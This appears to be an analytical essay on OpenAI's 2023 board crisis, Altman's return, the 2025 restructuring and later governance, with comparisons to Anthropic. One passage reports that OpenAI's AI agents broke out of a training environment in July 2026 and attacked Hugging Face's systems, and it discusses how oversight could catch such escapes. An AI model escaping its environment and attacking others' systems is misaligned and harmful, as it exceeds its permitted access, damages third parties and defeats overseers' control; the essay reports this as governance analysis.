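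The FT doubted that any of Microsoft's alternatives would repeat the competitive leap it got from OpenAI, and so far that doubt has proved correct. Fortune's *Microsoft lost its way in the AI race* (2026) judged that the early alliance was not enough to keep Microsoft in first place.

The FT's suggestion that Microsoft's "business dependence" on OpenAI was starting to fade has held up less well. According to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026), OpenAI generated $10bn of revenue for Microsoft in the quarter ending in September 2026, about 11% of the total and more than Xbox. Microsoft can now get models elsewhere much more easily than in 2023, but it would struggle to replace OpenAI as a customer.

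## Altman's reinstatement, the new board and the conflict between safety and profit

### The agreement of 21 November

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive under an initial board of three, the Financial Times reported. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce and former chair of Twitter, became chair, and Larry Summers joined him. The third member, Adam D'Angelo, was the only director behind the firing who stayed, Fortune (2023) noted. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats.

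Although Altman was reinstated, the deal included concessions to the outgoing directors. He returned without a seat on the board that oversaw him, one of the directors who had fired him stayed on, and an independent review would examine what had happened. Shear, the interim chief executive for about two days, called the deal the "pathway that maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders".

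In *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Taylor promised the staff a larger board and better governance, but set no dates. They did not say who would fill the other seats, whether Altman would regain his seat, or whether the nonprofit would keep control of the business. Taylor and Summers ran the review without D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman.

### The argument of the rift essay

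Waters and Thornhill published *OpenAI and the rift at the heart of Silicon Valley* within days of the deal. They start with a contradiction in Altman, who had spent the year promoting AI to heads of state while warning that it might lead to human extinction. They see two sets of beliefs behind this. One is Silicon Valley's usual techno-capitalism, which holds that a sufficiently disruptive idea can take over the world with enough venture capital and ambition. Altman had watched this work at Y Combinator. The other is long-termism, which is unusually cautious about new technology.

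People with both outlooks had worked together at OpenAI for years. According to Waters and Thornhill, "the demands of capital" turned them against each other. OpenAI had taken Microsoft's money to pay for larger models, and Altman's ambition to make it the next big technology company then conflicted with the mission that the nonprofit board still had to protect. When the directors used their power, the staff and Microsoft forced them to give way.

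The last step has the best evidence. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher, told the FT that the board had the power "on paper", but that much of it seemed to lie with Altman personally, the employees and Microsoft. The staff letter and Microsoft's hiring offer support his view.

Waters and Thornhill then ask whether the crisis came from a flaw in OpenAI's design, in which case it says little about other companies, or from a rift running through the whole industry. They leave the question open. The people they quote are less reserved:

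- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said OpenAI's founders had recognised that the commercial impulse could lead to disaster and had now "succumbed" to it.
- Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a prominent supporter of effective altruism, favours "thoughtful governance structures" but found them "less robust than one would hope". He wanted more regulation.
- Ord said OpenAI had at least been accountable to something other than profit. He saw no alternative, because he didn't see governments doing anything.

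An unnamed investor who knows Altman well told the FT that Altman takes the risks seriously but wants to be "one of the great people in history". Russell also thought that the vested interest "isn't just the money". If they are right, a cap on profits or a chief executive without shares would remove only part of that interest.

Waters and Thornhill also write at length about the backlash against long-termism. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the FT it was "preposterous" to think AI could threaten humanity, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had called people who warn of such risks a cult. Other critics said that giving future people equal weight could justify subjugating those alive now. Russell answered that most long-termists discount the interests of distant generations. That is probably not true of the movement's leading thinkers, since Ord and MacAskill have both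 argued against valuing people's wellbeing less merely because they live later.

This debate conveys the mood in Silicon Valley that month, but nobody has shown that a disagreement about future generations decided how any of the directors voted.

### Toner's paper

The essay's most specific evidence of a clash inside the boardroom is a paper that Toner wrote with two colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *Decoding Intentions*, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) asked how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. Their answer was "costly signals", which are statements or actions that will make the sender lose something if it backs down. CSET lists three case studies, on military AI, governments' commitments to democratic AI, and companies releasing language models. OpenAI is a subject of the third.

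Waters and Thornhill write that the paper "implicitly criticised Altman for releasing ChatGPT without any 'detailed safety testing' first". This is a little too strong. The passage compares ChatGPT with GPT-4, which OpenAI released with a system card, a public document describing the model's risks. Toner and her co-authors wrote that OpenAI had not felt the need to "perform or publish such detailed safety testing" for ChatGPT, presumably because customers were already using the model behind it. So they did not claim that OpenAI had done no detailed testing, and the passage criticises the company without naming Altman.

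The essay is right about the larger point. Toner and her co-authors wrote that ChatGPT's release had led competitors to speed up or get around their safety reviews, and that this resembled the race to the bottom OpenAI said it wanted to avoid. They contrasted it with Anthropic, which held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar. Anthropic gave up revenue by waiting, which by their reasoning made its commitment to safety more believable.

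Waters and Thornhill do not mention Altman's response to the paper. The New York Times reported that week that Altman had reprimanded Toner and then tried to push her off the board. In an email to colleagues, he called the paper dangerous to the company at a time when the FTC was investigating OpenAI's use of data. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis.

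Altman's objection was reasonable, because a director who publicly praises a competitor's safety record can damage the company. But Toner's job was to oversee him, and the other directors could reasonably worry about a chief executive who tried to remove an overseer for criticising the company. Although the paper was about safety, the dispute over it was about control of the board, so the dispute is at least as good evidence for the directors' complaint about oversight as for a clash of philosophies.

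### Other readings of the crisis

The Washington Post described a rift before Waters and Thornhill did, in an 18 November report by De Vynck, Tiku and Verma (2023) headlined *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry*. A day later The Economist published *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023), which contrasted "doomers", who fear unchecked AI, with "boomers", who want to press ahead. More usefully, Waters and Thornhill explained why the two outlooks collided at OpenAI when they did, citing the cost of building large models.

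The Economist's two camps do not fit the people involved well. Sutskever, whose job was to keep superhuman AI under control, sided first with the board and then with Altman, who had warned that AI could cause human extinction. Nearly all employees signed the staff letter, almost certainly including most of OpenAI's safety researchers. If the staff had divided by their views on AI risk, the board would probably have had far more support.

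The later testimony and the WilmerHale review support a second explanation, that the directors had simply stopped trusting Altman. According to OODA Loop, Taylor said in March 2024 that the review also found the old board had acted in good faith.

Waters and Thornhill were careful not to say outright that a dispute over safety had led to the vote. They wrote that the directors had not explained the immediate cause beyond Altman's lack of candour. But their article moved directly from the board's statement to the tension between ambition and mission, and many readers will have taken that tension as the real reason for the firing. Their account is much stronger on why the firing failed, because money and jobs were clearly the deciding factors.

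Academic writers have continued to present the crisis as a clash of beliefs. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) says it exposed a tension between rapid commercialisation, which Altman favoured, and a more cautious approach. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes "a victory of the capitalists over the catastrophists", though only to the extent that the affair reflected the debate over existential risk. The phrase is defensible with that condition. The investors and staff did win, but the directors they defeated objected more to Altman's conduct than to capitalism.

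The third explanation is that the board was inept. Other FT commentary that week, none of it by Waters, tended to support this view. *OpenAI's turbulent weekend*, an unsigned piece, mocked the company's "comical corporate governance" and complained that the directors had themselves not been fully candid about their reasons. It also used Altman's term "tribe" to describe the safety and commercial camps.

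Thornhill wrote a separate Financial Times column without Waters. An entrepreneur close to OpenAI told him that the board had been "incredibly principled and brave" in confronting Altman but was "rightly being attacked for incompetence". Thornhill himself thought it would be a "tragic mistake" to give up on holding AI companies' leaders to account. (The column calls all four directors independent, which is wrong, because Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist.)

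Better preparation might have kept some of the staff on the directors' side, but it would not have given the board another source of money or computers. The board's ineptitude is therefore more an addition to Waters and Thornhill's explanation of the defeat than an alternative to it.

### The enlarged board and the plan to end nonprofit control

Waters and Thornhill ended by noting that the new board had yet to say what it would change to keep OpenAI to its mission. OpenAI gave its first answer in March 2024, when it announced three more directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the head of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Altman returned to the board with them, less than four months after losing his seat.

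The entrepreneur in Thornhill's column had feared that a board of "normal tech people" would not take safety seriously. The new directors were experienced executives, but OpenAI did not present any of them as an expert on AI safety. The board adopted a stricter policy on conflicts of interest, set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers and created a committee on the company's mission. The hotline was a sensible response to the old board's trouble finding out what was going on. None of these measures made the directors less dependent on investors or staff.

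Several senior people who had worked on safety left OpenAI that year, including Sutskever, who went on to co-found Safe Superintelligence, and Lilian Weng, who had led safety systems and left in November. OpenAI also disbanded its team on long-term risks in May.

After the firing, investors began demanding that OpenAI give up its nonprofit form, according to *Inside OpenAI's controversial plan to abandon its nonprofit*. OpenAI then planned to separate the commercial company from the charity, which would have been left doing philanthropy. A former employee called this "wild", because the whole idea had been to put guardrails on the profit motive. The old directors had made serious use of their power only once, and doing so gave investors a strong reason to want it abolished.

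OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states and could have blocked it. Under the revised proposal, the nonprofit would keep ultimate control and receive a large stake in a public benefit corporation, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI ditches plan to convert to for-profit business* (2025). A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Musk's lawyer said, "This changes nothing." Not For Private Gain, a coalition campaigning against the restructuring, thought the revised proposal might be a step in the right direction but noted that it removed the caps on investors' profits.

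### The October 2025 restructuring

OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, put the value of the nonprofit's stake at about $130bn and said the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, remained in control. The main terms, including those the attorneys general obtained, were these:

- The Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company.
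- Its Safety and Security Committee can require new safety measures, and can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- The Foundation owns 26% of the company and will get more shares if the company's value rises tenfold within 15 years.
- The attorneys general meet the nonprofit's board twice a year and senior staff four times a year, and OpenAI must give them 21 days' notice before restricting the nonprofit's powers.

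The nonprofit's stake is well above the 10% to 20% first proposed, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*. In exchange, the nonprofit gave up its claim to all profits above the cap, which could have been worth far more if OpenAI succeeded on the scale it hoped for. Not For Private Gain compared the old and new structures and found that the nonprofit would no longer govern AGI once OpenAI had developed it. OpenAI did keep its charter, including a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to AGI and start helping it instead.

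The committee's power over releases is an improvement on 2023, when the directors could fire the chief executive but had few smaller ways to force a change. Delaying one model would upset investors and staff much less than removing Altman did, so directors might be willing to do it.

OpenAI's written policies on board oversight of risk now compare well with those of other developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave it 90% for oversight by a board-level risk committee, the joint highest score among 12 companies. Nine of the others scored 10% or less. In practice, however, Altman or someone he designates still makes the first decision on whether a model is safe to release, as Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

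The committee's parent board is the weakest point. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to control, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical campaign page. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The two directors who do not sit on the company's board are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The Foundation appointed Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before its deadline for adding a second such director.

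OpenAI has also had difficult cases under its conflict-of-interest policy. *OpenAI Report Card* cites a $20bn contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the restructuring, while Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held personal stakes in Cerebras. Such stakes need not break the rules if directors disclose them and stay out of the decision, but when three of OpenAI's leaders hold them, the company has fewer disinterested people to check the terms.

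In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general opened an investigation. The committee is best known for its power to halt releases, but that power would have come too late because the agents escaped during training. To prevent a repeat, the committee would have to use its broader authority over safety measures. It would also need to know what was happening inside the company early enough to act, and the directors of 2023 had complained that they lacked this kind of information.

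In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 15% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level. He said that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify.

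### One company's flaw or the industry's

Waters and Thornhill compared OpenAI with two other attempts to protect safety from commercial pressure. The founders of DeepMind, the British laboratory that Google bought, had fought for more independence inside the company, but in 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other AI research. Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI over safety, took minority investments from Google and Amazon and let an independent trust appoint some of its directors.

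Anthropic's arrangement has lasted, and more of its details are now public. When the company listed its shares in November 2026, the trust could appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. The founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also had not seen any explicit requirement that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

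Some investors have the opposite worry. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits*, a Wall Street Journal opinion piece, argued that directors who serve a mission are accountable to nobody and may sacrifice shareholders without helping humanity. He cites the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose owner, Unilever, could not remove the directors responsible for protecting its social mission. Fried is right that such directors have considerable legal power, but OpenAI's directors had it in 2023 and still had to reinstate Altman within five days. Investors therefore probably have less to fear from them than Fried suggests.

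Competition has affected Anthropic even without a boardroom crisis. Axios's *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that in early 2026 the company narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model. The new policy promises delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". There is a case for this change because a company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But it makes Anthropic's caution depend on what its rivals do, whoever appoints the directors. This is fairly strong evidence that the problem Waters and Thornhill described extends beyond OpenAI.

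OpenAI's design still mattered, in a way nobody quoted in the essay foresaw. Ord had seen no sign of governments acting, and Tallinn had called for new regulation, but in 2025 two state attorneys general used existing charity law to keep the nonprofit in control and secure its safety committee's powers. They could do this because OpenAI had started as a charity. Anthropic has always been a public benefit corporation, so officials could not use the same law to stop its founders and trustees if they agreed to weaken the trust.
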